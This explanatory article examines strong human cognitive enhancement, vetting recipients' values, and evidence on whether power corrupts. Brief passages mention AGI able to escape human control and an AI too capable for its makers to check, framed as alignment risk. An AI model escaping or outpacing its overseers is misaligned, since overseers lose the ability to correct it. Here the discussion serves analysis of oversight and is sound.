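# Checking the values of people given powerful cognitive enhancement, and deciding who receives it

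## Ways of making people much more intelligent, and the problem they raise

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that improves a healthy person's ability to solve problems by thinking. Drinking coffee before an exam is a mild, short-lived example. Advocates have proposed much stronger methods, including editing the genes of embryos, implanting electrodes in the brain and copying a whole brain into a computer. None of these has yet made anyone much more intelligent. If one of them ever works, or if a few people get sole use of a very capable artificial intelligence (AI), those few may be able to outthink anyone who tries to oversee them. Other people would then want to know who should have such an advantage and how to tell what those who have it intend to do with it.

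### Terms

Much of the recent writing on the subject comes from one advocate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who publishes online as tsvibt. In his January 2026 essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), he defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where the obstacle is thinking rather than muscle or money. This includes ability in mathematics and engineering, as well as judgement, charisma and good performance under stress, but not kindness, agreeableness or conscientiousness. A method could therefore succeed completely by this standard while only making its users better at pursuing the goals they already had.

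In practice the definition narrows to IQ, because a trait that nobody can measure is hard to raise. Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. Strong enhancement means raising an average person to genius, or an ordinary genius to the level of the world's best, which is a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points. A separate *FAQ* on weak methods of enhancement puts the cut-off at 2.5 SD, or about 38 points, and calls the line arbitrary.

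An intelligence tool is an external system, today an AI model, that gives its user cognitive abilities others lack and that someone else can take away. A simple example is a calculator that only one candidate has in an exam and that the invigilator can confiscate. A recipient is anyone who gets either strong enhancement or restricted access to a powerful intelligence tool.

A person's values are what that person would pursue if nobody were watching and nobody could punish them. What someone does with a full wallet found on an empty street reveals their values in a way that handing it in while a policeman watches does not. Value drift is a change in those values over time that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. For example, a doctor might enter medicine to treat the poor and twenty years later turn away anyone without good insurance. Her values have drifted if her younger self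 would have been appalled, but not if she has only learned that hospitals need money to stay open and would have accepted that point at twenty-five.

Verifying someone's values means obtaining evidence about them that a person with bad values could not easily fake. A job applicant's claim to be honest is not such evidence, since a thief would say the same thing. A treasurer who kept accurate books for ten years at a club where nobody checked them has given some evidence of honesty, because a thief would have had to pass up ten years of chances to steal.

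### Where each route stands

Drugs improve healthy people's cognition very little. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared three stimulants with placebo in rested adults. They measured each effect as the difference between drug and placebo scores divided by the standard deviation of scores, a scale on which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, had an effect of 0.12. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) had an effect of 0.21, mostly on recall and sustained attention, and d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. If the tasks were equivalent to IQ tests, which they only loosely resemble, modafinil would add about two points and methylphenidate about three. Another meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, puts modafinil's effect at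 0.10.

The drugs worsened performance on a harder task. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave volunteers the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that will fit under a limit. People on any of the three drugs spent longer and tried more steps than people on placebo, yet chose less valuable sets. Their search became so much more random that above-average performers tended to fall below average, and vice versa.

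What enthusiasts call Algernon's law is a general reason to expect this sort of disappointment. If a simple change to the brain raised intelligence without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (tsvibt, 2024) lists the ways around this. People can select for intelligence more strongly than nature did, use materials that weren't available to evolution, such as wires and electric power, or accept drawbacks that no longer matter, such as a brain that needs more food. Stimulants don't clearly use any of these, but each of the more ambitious methods is meant to use at least one.

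Electrical stimulation through the scalp has made little progress. Trials often combine it with mental exercises. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out to pool these trials in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, they described the added value for healthy adults as still unclear.

By tsvibt's estimate, present brain implants make fewer than 10,000 connections with the brain, and a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a different problem in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their 2025 book about the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People can already take in information quickly from a screen. To improve on that, an implant would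 have to write skills and beliefs in whatever format the brain stores them, and nobody has decoded that format.

Gene editing in adults would require editing a great many brain cells at once. tsvibt optimistically puts the maximum gain at 2 or 3 standard deviations, because many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood, the childhood periods for learning have passed, and many cells would never receive the edit.

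Embryos are where the evidence is best, and also where the gap between present and promised gains is widest. Geneticists can add up the effects of many DNA variants into a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from the genome. Current scores for IQ account for a little over 12 per cent of the variation between people, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Suppose a couple has ten embryos and picks the one with the highest score. The best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 SD above the middle, and siblings vary only about 0.7 times as much as strangers do. The expected gain is then

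1.54 × 0.7 × 0.35 × 15 ≈ 5.7 IQ points.

The true figure is probably lower, since such scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. A lower figure would fit the *FAQ* on weak methods, which says that no existing method realistically averages a gain of half an SD (7.5 points), though embryo selection comes close and sometimes gets there. Parents who pay for embryo selection mainly want to lower the risk of disease.

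The large estimates come from repeating the selection. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom wrote an early paper on this method, called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would grow new eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos, combine them, and choose again, repeating this for several generations in the laboratory before any child is born. tsvibt estimates that this or related techniques could raise the score by 10 SD. He rounds the correlation between the score and intelligence down to one third and gets 3.3 SD of actual intelligence, or about 50 IQ points. But this calculation takes a correlation that geneticists measured among ordinary people and applies it to genomes far outside the range of any that have ever existed. The laboratory work is also unfinished. The main bottleneck is getting the cell's epigenomic state right, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes it uses,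 so that an embryo can develop healthily.

Whole brain emulation would scan a human brain and run it as software, which its operators could then speed up or copy. Researchers partly understand what neurons do within a second, but know much less about the slower processes that thinking also needs. tsvibt thinks emulation is the route most likely to produce a mind with distorted values. The deep brain structures that underlie much of a person's motivation are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. Engineers would fill the gaps in the model with whatever seemed to work.

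The last route uses machines to extend thought, without changing the brain. The idea dates from the early days of computing. IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification* traces it to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby and to Douglas Engelbart, whose group at the research institute SRI began building such tools in the early 1960s. In his 2024 survey, tsvibt dismissed language models as a means of strong enhancement with a single "no". That answer may be out of date after two years of AI development, and his test was deep philosophical insight, which a user doesn't need to gain a dangerous lead over other people. For that, the user needs a capable model that others cannot have, and in 2026 some developers began limiting their strongest models to chosen users.

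### Three properties that matter for control

Three things matter more than the size of the gain to anyone trying to govern these routes: whether the recipient is an adult who can be assessed first, whether the gain can be reversed, and how fast it arrives.

| Route | State in 2026 | Adult to assess first? | Can anyone take it back? | Speed once available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | In use; small effects | Yes | Yes, the drug wears off | Hours |
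| Stimulation through the scalp | In trials; benefit unclear | Yes | Largely, by ending the sessions | Days to weeks |
| Implants | Medical uses; no large gain in intelligence | Yes | In part: switching off is easy, removal takes surgery | Probably months or years of adaptation |
| Gene editing in adults | Hypothetical | Yes | Probably not | Probably months or years |
| Embryo selection and editing | Selection on sale, a few points; strong version hypothetical | No | No | 15 to 20 years or more |
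| Whole brain emulation | Hypothetical | The original person, yes; the copy may differ | Only while the operators control every copy | Possibly very fast |
| AI models used by a few | In use | Yes | Yes, apart from what the user has already learned or built | At once |

The entries on reversing a gain are mostly inferred from how each method works, because nobody has ever had to reverse a strong enhancement.

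Access to AI models is very easy for a gatekeeper (the person or body that decides who receives enhancement or access and can withdraw it) to control, since a developer can vet a customer and later close the account. The drawback is speed, because a user with bad intentions can do a great deal after logging in before anyone suspects them.

When embryos are enhanced, the gatekeeper has nobody whose values it can assess. It could assess the parents, but children do not reliably adopt their parents' values. The delay partly compensates for this, because teachers, friends and neighbours have most of two decades to get to know the child before she holds any position of power. But they cannot undo the enhancement if they dislike what they see.

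With editing and implants in adults, an assessor can look into the recipient's past, but the gain may be permanent, so it is important that the assessor is right the first time. A gradual treatment would help, since doctors could stop halfway. Emulation could be worse than any of these. Even a careful examination of the volunteer would reveal little about a copy that engineers had patched together by trial and error, and a copy that had reached other computers could not be recalled.

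### The case for it, and whether it would come too late

The people who press hardest for strong enhancement mostly want it to help with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. They are especially concerned with aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is solvable in principle but beyond present researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only feels right. Alchemists had the same trouble, but their failures did them little harm. Yudkowsky and Soares think a failed attempt at superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody would learn from it. They also argue that handing the problem to an AI wouldn't help, because an AI clever enough to solve it would be clever enough to be dangerous,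 and its makers could not check its answer.

The remaining option is to make humans more intelligent. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting unworkable ideas to work. The argument also holds that humans come "pre-aligned", because an enhanced person would still have a human brain and human emotions. The case depends mostly on this premise. It is plausible as a comparison with machines but much weaker as a guarantee about particular people, since human brains and emotions have also produced many tyrants.

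*HIA and X-risk part 1*, by tsvibt, makes a broader case, which includes a version of the reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. He concedes that this isn't a proof, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collects reasons why the argument might fail. Research that makes AI more powerful offers more experiments to run and is easier to divide among many people than alignment research, so it might attract most of the new talent. He also says that gaining intelligence without wisdom could be like a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

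The most common objection is that enhancement would take too long. A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 post that urges philanthropists to fund this work, points out that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years. That would be too late if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. AGI is an AI with general problem-solving ability that could improve itself and escape human control. The commenter would rather work on alignment directly and let a safe AI develop human enhancement afterwards.

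Benson-Tilsen replies at length in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, where reprogenetics means genetic choices that parents make for future children. He grants the core of the objection: if AGI comes within 15 years, this route is almost useless. But he doubts that anyone should be confident of that date, because he thinks today's models owe most of their ability to imitating human work. Then he does a calculation. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, and suppose enhanced people could remove the danger for good in year 40 instead of year 50. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those dates:

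0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or five percentage points of extinction risk. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent it is still about one point.

The arithmetic is right, but it generously assumes that the yearly chance stays constant for half a century while AI research continues, and that the enhanced people succeed completely. The claim about imitation is also weaker than the rest, because he concedes that other training methods and the speed of computers explain part of the recent progress.

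Methods for adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but he doesn't expect them to arrive sooner unless someone funds them on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He guesses that development would take decades, because a researcher who tries something new on an adult brain may wait a year for one data point, while geneticists can learn from billions of people who already exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not really dispute the objection. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development and is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They want governments to stop the race first and give enhanced researchers years or decades to work. On that reading, the case for strong enhancement depends on a halt that has not happened. Without a halt, people who gain a large cognitive advantage in the near future will almost certainly get it from AI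 models, and the biological routes will matter later or not at all.

### Choosing, checking and limiting

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is reasonable to fear a power grab by enhanced people. They expect the problem to be tractable if the recipients "start out visibly altruistic and charitable", if their intelligence rises slowly, and if they work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Elsewhere on the If Anyone Builds It site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* claims that people have a chance of telling who is actually kind from who is somewhat sociopathic. A chance is weak assurance when the stakes are this high, and an ambitious and ruthless candidate would take care to appear altruistic.

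The first task is to choose recipients, which calls for screening, or assessment before anyone grants enhancement or access. The second is monitoring, which continues that assessment over the years afterwards. Monitoring may get harder just as it becomes more important. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen warns that society has no experience of such people, and might be worse at noticing when they are lying or mistaken and at punishing them when they do wrong. Ashby's law of requisite variety, as summarised by IEEE, holds that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system it regulates. Ashby used it to argue for extending human thought with machines, but it also gives reason to worry that overseers could not control a recipient who can think of more moves than they can answer.

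The third task is to limit what recipients can do, so that society can survive a mistake in choosing or checking them. One limit is to withdraw the gain in intelligence, if a gatekeeper can do so, as with an AI model. Otherwise, the limits have to come from controlling the money, equipment and authority a recipient would need to hurt anyone.

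## Whether a person's values survive a large increase in intelligence

Choosing recipients for their good character only makes sense if they keep it once they are far more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a version of this assumption in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is mostly about machines that far exceed human ability. He lists several ways to give such a mind acceptable motives, including augmentation, which means taking a mind that already has them, most obviously a person's, and raising its intelligence. *Superintelligence 14*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of a brain emulation, which would probably have human desires, at least at first.

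The argument has four premises:

1. The person has acceptable motives before the enhancement.
2. The enhancement raises the person's ability without altering those motives.
3. Nothing the person later learns or experiences replaces them.
4. Motives that lead to acceptable conduct in someone of ordinary ability also do so in someone of far greater ability.

If all four are true, the enhanced person will act acceptably, though Bostrom does not offer this as a proof. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, a summary of the relevant chapter, John Danaher (2014) explains that augmentation looks attractive mainly if the other methods prove too difficult. He adds that it might exaggerate the person's existing flaws, and says he would welcome a superintelligent Florence Nightingale but not a superintelligent Hitler.

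Even if the gatekeeper chooses someone with good values, things could go wrong in four ways. The treatment might alter their motives directly, as some drugs do. Understanding more might lead them to revise their values. Their new position in society might change them. Or their values might stay the same but not cover the new situations they face.

People sometimes change their values for good reasons, as when a slave-owner's son becomes an abolitionist. A rough test for telling such a change from corruption is to ask whether the person changed because of something they learned, and whether their earlier self would have accepted it as a reason.

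### Treatments that change what people want

The nearest evidence on direct changes comes from Parkinson's disease. Many patients take drugs that replace or imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger that the disease depletes. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* that some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, overspend, gorge on sweets or become preoccupied with sex. This is a clear case of corruption, because the patients have learned nothing that would justify the new desire, and the prospect would probably have dismayed them beforehand.

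Some patients also have deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send current into small brain regions involved in movement. Circuits for emotion and self-restraint run close by, so the current may affect them too, though researchers disagree about how often.

Pham and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, gave questionnaires to 40 patients before surgery and again after three months of stimulation. The patients scored lower on persistence, the tendency to carry on despite tiredness or frustration, and on self-transcendence, where a low score indicates a more self-centred outlook. Their relatives reported that they had become more likely to act without thinking. The researchers compared more than a dozen scores, so one of these results could easily be due to chance. De Haan and colleagues (2017) observe in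 *Becoming more oneself?* that the patients, unlike their relatives, reported no change in their impulsiveness. If recipients of a cognitive implant were equally unaware of changes in themselves, asking them whether they had changed would not be enough.

In 2018 Gilbert and colleagues called the belief that deep brain stimulation changes personality a "bubble" that needed deflating. Kubu and colleagues, a group of clinicians, replied in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (2019) that the question is hard to study, because Parkinson's disease and the side effects of treating it can themselves alter mood, personality and thinking. Doctors also tend to reduce the dopamine drugs after successful surgery, which can leave patients apathetic. Psychologists also disagree about how to define personality, according to a 2025 review, *Deep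 Brain Stimulation*. Wilt and colleagues reviewed the research and found very little evidence that personality traits change. However, most of the studies were small and only one was a randomised trial, so the research would probably have missed all but the largest effects.

The most careful study since then is reassuring. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked patients before surgery to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their partners or other carers then rated these characteristics before the operation and 6 and 12 months after it. Of the 49 patients who finished the study, 4 reported a substantial loss in at least one characteristic and 23 reported a substantial gain. The carers' ratings were similar, with losses in 4 patients and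 gains in 21. But the study had no comparison group, and it could not detect a new vice, such as gambling, because it tracked only characteristics that patients already had and feared losing.

A direct change to the brain can also undo an earlier one. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* covers a study in which Thomson and colleagues interviewed eleven patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months afterwards. Some described personality changes that were hard on the caregiver, mostly where the disease had progressed. It is hard to call the change corruption in other cases, where stimulation brought back the person the patient had been before the illness.

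These results suggest that most people would keep their personality through a modest implant, and that a few might not. They are weaker evidence about values, because most researchers measured traits such as impulsiveness and few measured what the patients wanted to achieve in life. An implant with a million connections would also interfere with far more of the brain than a stimulator does. Doctors can usually correct a stimulator's side effects by changing its settings, but they could not do that with edited genes. Emulation might be riskier still. Bostrom (2012) thought in *The Superintelligent Will* that a faithful copy of a person might inherit the person's motives, but warned that copying, running or enhancing it could easily corrupt them.

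### What intelligence implies about values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason not to count on a treatment that leaves motives alone to make recipients better people simply by helping them understand more. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He claims that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something a person or machine pursues for its own sake. A brilliant planner could cure malaria or run a protection racket. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

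One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and therefore want to do it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate people, a strong enough desire might override them. An excellent planner might also lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday and would choose agony on that day over the mildest pain on any other. This may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. A later paper, *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, leaves aside whether objective moral truths exist, on the grounds that no experiment can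 currently settle the question.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and he stated it for artificial ones. It does not imply that intelligence and kindness are unrelated in people. It also leaves open whether a person's values would change as their intelligence rose. Bostrom emphasises how alike human minds are. He points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. This similarity helps the augmentation argument a little, because a recipient would start with the usual human capacity for sympathy and shame. A person might also be able to grasp and care about moral truths, if there are any, in a way that an arbitrary machine could not.

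Bostrom also gives a reason to expect values to last. Someone who wants to end malaria is more likely to succeed if she still wants to in ten years, so she has a reason to guard against losing that desire. A more intelligent person should see this more clearly. But the same reasoning would lead a cruel person to protect his cruelty. People also often let their values drift, perhaps because they are unsure what those values are, and sometimes they change them on purpose. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. By the test above, this is not corruption, since the earlier self expected the change and chose it.

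### Whether cleverer people cooperate more

Experiments with games give some idea of how more intelligent people actually treat others. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested 792 students at the University of Warwick for *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2019. In one version, they put high and low scorers on a reasoning test into separate groups without telling them why. Each student then played the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner.

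The two groups cooperated about equally at first. Over time the high scorers' cooperation rate rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40 per cent.

The high scorers do not seem to have been kinder. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups were about equally likely to agree that they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but risked 23 points in every later round. Proto and colleagues think these players failed to apply a rule they already understood. The high scorers had cooperated when they could expect to gain from it, and when the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, except in one session.

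The high scorers did not take advantage of weaker players either. *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment in which groups that mixed high and low scorers cooperated more overall than separate groups. Low scorers gained from the mixing, while high scorers lost.

In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) gave players information about each other's intelligence. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In another game, two players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. The more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they wanted, and gave way only when the payoffs were more unequal. Recipients of strong enhancement would also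 know that they were more intelligent than other people, so this experiment is closer to their situation than the earlier ones.

It would still be unsafe to apply these results to someone 50 IQ points above everyone she deals with. The students differed in intelligence by ordinary amounts, and all of them could retaliate. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, a player can expect three more rounds on average. A player who cheats gains 2 points but, if the partner retaliates from then on, loses 23 points a round, or about 69 in total. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 2/69, or about 3 per cent. If a recipient finds a way of cheating that gains her 52 points instead of 2, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of retaliation is below 52/69, or about 75 per cent. Greater intelligence could both increase what she gains by cheating and make it less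 likely that anyone notices, so she could decide to cheat by the same reasoning that led clever students to cooperate.

### Reflection and corruption

Recipients might also reason their way to new values. Danaher imagines a superintelligent person who comes to believe that it is wrong to bring new people into existence (anti-natalism) and that it would be best if humanity came to an end. He presents this as an example of augmentation corrupting someone. But the person reached these views by reasoning, and philosophers of ordinary intelligence have defended anti-natalism. The change could be the result of legitimate reflection, and other people would still have reason to worry about it.

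A less extreme case is harder to judge. Suppose a civil servant believes in democracy, and a gatekeeper chooses her for enhancement partly for that reason. Five years later, she sincerely concludes that democracy is a mistake. She argues that voters can no longer follow the most important decisions and that a council of people like her would govern better.

Whether her values have changed depends on why she believed in democracy. If she thought elections were the best way to protect people's welfare, she has changed her mind about a fact and still wants what she always wanted. If she thought people have a right to govern themselves even when they do it badly, she has given up a value. What her earlier self would have said about the change may depend on how the question was worded. She would have said yes if asked whether she would want to follow the evidence wherever it led, but no if asked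 whether she would want to rule without elections.

An enhanced person may conclude that people like her should be in charge, for reasons too difficult for anyone else to check. That conclusion is suspicious because it favours her, and a clever person is good at finding arguments for what she already wants, perhaps without realising it.

A recipient's values can change through reflection or through corruption, and outsiders often won't be able to tell which has happened. Being able to tell wouldn't protect them either, because a sincere recipient who abolished elections would do as much damage as a corrupt one. Outsiders can more easily judge how she acts on her conclusion. She could publish her argument, answer her critics and ask the voters to agree, or she could find a way around them. A gatekeeper could ask every recipient to promise in advance never to go around the voters, however convinced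 they become. Society would then sometimes reject correct advice, and the promise would mean little to a recipient who had stopped caring about promises.

### Ability without wisdom

Sometimes a person's values stay the same after enhancement but don't settle what the person should do. For example, a doctor may have always believed in respecting her patients' choices. After enhancement, she can persuade almost any patient to choose almost anything. She had assumed that patients make up their own minds, and she now has to decide what respecting their choices means when she can control them. Her decision will not be value drift, because she had no earlier view on the question, but for the same reason no assessor could have learned her answer beforehand.

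In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen warns that society has no experience of highly enhanced people. That inexperience extends to their upbringing. Parents, schools and friends know how to pass on values to ordinary people and support them, but their methods might work less well on people who are very different. He adds that nobody understands the far end of human ability well enough to predict what such people would be like. He considers many of the essay's arguments against enhancement wrong or exaggerated, but says that some give him real pause.

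One argument is that enhancement might make people more capable but no wiser, like a three-year-old with an adult's strength. The child would do little harm if she also gained an adult's self-control. But enhancement is unlikely to improve capability and wisdom equally because, as one reader of the essay complained, wisdom has no equivalent of the IQ test.

Another commenter made a related argument in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Supposing their own IQ to be 145, the commenter estimated that about 11 million people were more intelligent, yet almost none of them were trying to do anything about the danger from AI. (The commenter later lowered the estimate because it had assumed that the whole world has the average IQ of rich countries.) Ten years ago, the reason might have been that those people hadn't thought about the subject. Now it seemed to the commenter that intelligence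 does little for "strategic competence", roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. If so, more intelligence would do little about humanity's main weakness, and might create more and harder problems for humanity to handle.

Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking it through, but guessed that strategic competence, like wisdom, philosophical ability, understanding other people and organising large groups, takes high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. If so, people who have those traits would achieve much more with a higher IQ. People who lack them could partly compensate with intelligence, but inefficiently, as when someone with no natural gift for empathy learns to understand others through very hard work. He concluded that enhancement would still be very valuable, but that finding ways to improve the other traits, for instance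 through good parenting, would also be important.

The commenter's evidence is not very strong. A brilliant mathematician may ignore AI because she thinks the danger is small, or because she would rather do mathematics, and neither shows that she is bad at strategy. But Benson-Tilsen's own guess is enough to cast doubt on the last premise of the augmentation argument. A kind person with poor judgement does limited harm while her abilities are ordinary, but could do a great deal with far greater abilities, even if her motives stayed the same. Gatekeepers would therefore need to look for good judgement as well as good intentions.

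A recipient's position among other people would change too. Benson-Tilsen suggests that people who know they are the cleverest around might become overconfident about when they may break rules, and stop taking advice. The first recipients might also form a close community, make the same mistakes as one another and be less likely to point them out. Some changes are legitimate, as when a new minister discovers why a rule she used to criticise exists. But a recipient who stops listening because nobody can contradict her has learned nothing, and her earlier self would probably have been ashamed of her. These changes come from a person's position rather than from intelligence itself, so researchers can look for them in people who already hold power.

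## Whether holding power changes people

The British historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt, which can mean three different things. Power may change people's values. It may reveal values they already had. Or people with bad values may be more likely to seek power and to get it.

Suppose four of a town's ten chief building inspectors take bribes. If power changed them, they would have refused the same bribes in their first year, and many of their colleagues would also have become corrupt in the job. The town should then keep checking its inspectors for as long as they serve. If power only revealed what they were like, they took bribes as soon as a builder offered enough, and a good test might have identified them beforehand, so the town needs better screening. If the job attracts dishonest people, applicants were less honest on average than those who didn't apply, and the town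 could reduce bribery by choosing inspectors by lot from all its qualified staff.

The number of bribe-takers fits all three explanations, and more than one may be true. Most real organisations have the same problem, because they do not assign power at random. Researchers can assign it at random in an experiment, which removes the effect of who seeks power.

### Experiments with real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran two such experiments at a Swiss business school, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In one, they picked 162 students at random as leaders, and each leader made a single anonymous decision about how to divide money with followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more, in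 which case the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some had an extra option to take 150 more points, in which case their followers lost a total of 180.

An estimated 39 per cent of leaders with one follower and no extra option made a selfish choice. The figure was 61 per cent for leaders with more followers, 59 per cent for those with the extra option and 78 per cent for those with both.

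The other experiment had 168 leaders and ran for three stages of five rounds each. Before choosing the leaders, the researchers asked everyone how a responsible leader should divide the money. Only 3 per cent picked the selfish division, and the researchers told the whole group this result. Each leader started with one follower. The researchers gave 72 leaders, chosen at random, two more followers in the second stage and the extra option in the third. Of the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish division, 81 per cent of those given more power chose it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 per cent of the rest.

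Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a model of the leader's satisfaction, U:

U = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0).

In this model, a leader starts with some money and can earn more by shifting the division in her own favour. The norm is the largest shift that other people would accept. Each unit beyond it causes her discomfort, which falls as her power rises. She breaks the norm if she earns more from each unit than it causes her in discomfort. Power therefore changes people in this model by weakening their conscience.

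Another possible explanation for the results is that the leaders faced more temptation but their values stayed the same. If breaking a norm causes a person the same guilt however much she takes, she might refuse to cheat her followers for $1 but do it for $3. In the second experiment, the ordinary selfish choice earned a leader an extra $1 and the extra option earned her $3, and most of the increase in selfish choices came in the third stage, when the $3 option appeared. Adding followers also changed the temptation. When the leader took 50 points, a lone follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each, and the researchers acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person. The experiments are good evidence that people behave worse when they have more power, but not that their values change.

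Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, come closer to measuring a change in the person. They also varied leaders' power in a game with real payoffs, and found that leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles when reasoning about moral issues. Greater temptation explains this result less easily, although leaders who are thinking of taking the money may already be looking for ways to justify it.

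### Whether good character protects people

Several weeks before their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues gave the students a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Leaders with high honesty scores made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that power affected them less than it affected other leaders. With 168 leaders, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

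They also measured testosterone in the students' saliva. Power increased selfish choices in leaders with low testosterone, and the effect was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone. One experiment is not a good enough reason to choose recipients by their hormones. Leaders who scored high on conscientiousness also became more selfish as the game went on, averaged over both groups. The researchers had not predicted this and were reluctant to interpret it.

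Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured people's moral identity, meaning how important being caring, fair and generous was to their sense of who they were. In an experiment described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, they had 102 undergraduates write about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

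We would expect this if power reveals character. The design also avoids the main weakness of the Swiss experiments, because every student had the same options and only the feeling of power differed. But the design works only if writing about a memory can make someone feel powerful enough to act differently.

Psychologists call this technique priming, and other forms of it have a poor replication record. One well-known claim was that words associated with old age make people walk more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that researchers who could not reproduce such effects published their results as discoveries about when the effect occurs. Later, independent teams that had registered their plans in advance mostly failed to find the effect, and priming researchers have largely abandoned the field. When others questioned whether recalling power has reliable effects,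 Lammers, Dubois and colleagues replied in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017) that the effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. They may be right, but defenders of the old-age claim also explained failed replications by saying the effect occurs only under certain conditions.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 14,871 people whom researchers had briefly made to feel powerful. On average, the feeling had no significant effect on how much they did for others. These methods may do nothing, or they may make some people kinder and others more selfish, as DeCelles and colleagues would predict, and an average can't show which. The best evidence that good character protects people from the effects of power is an experiment of this kind, so it would be unwise to rely on character to protect recipients.

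### Evidence from larger reviews and from workplaces

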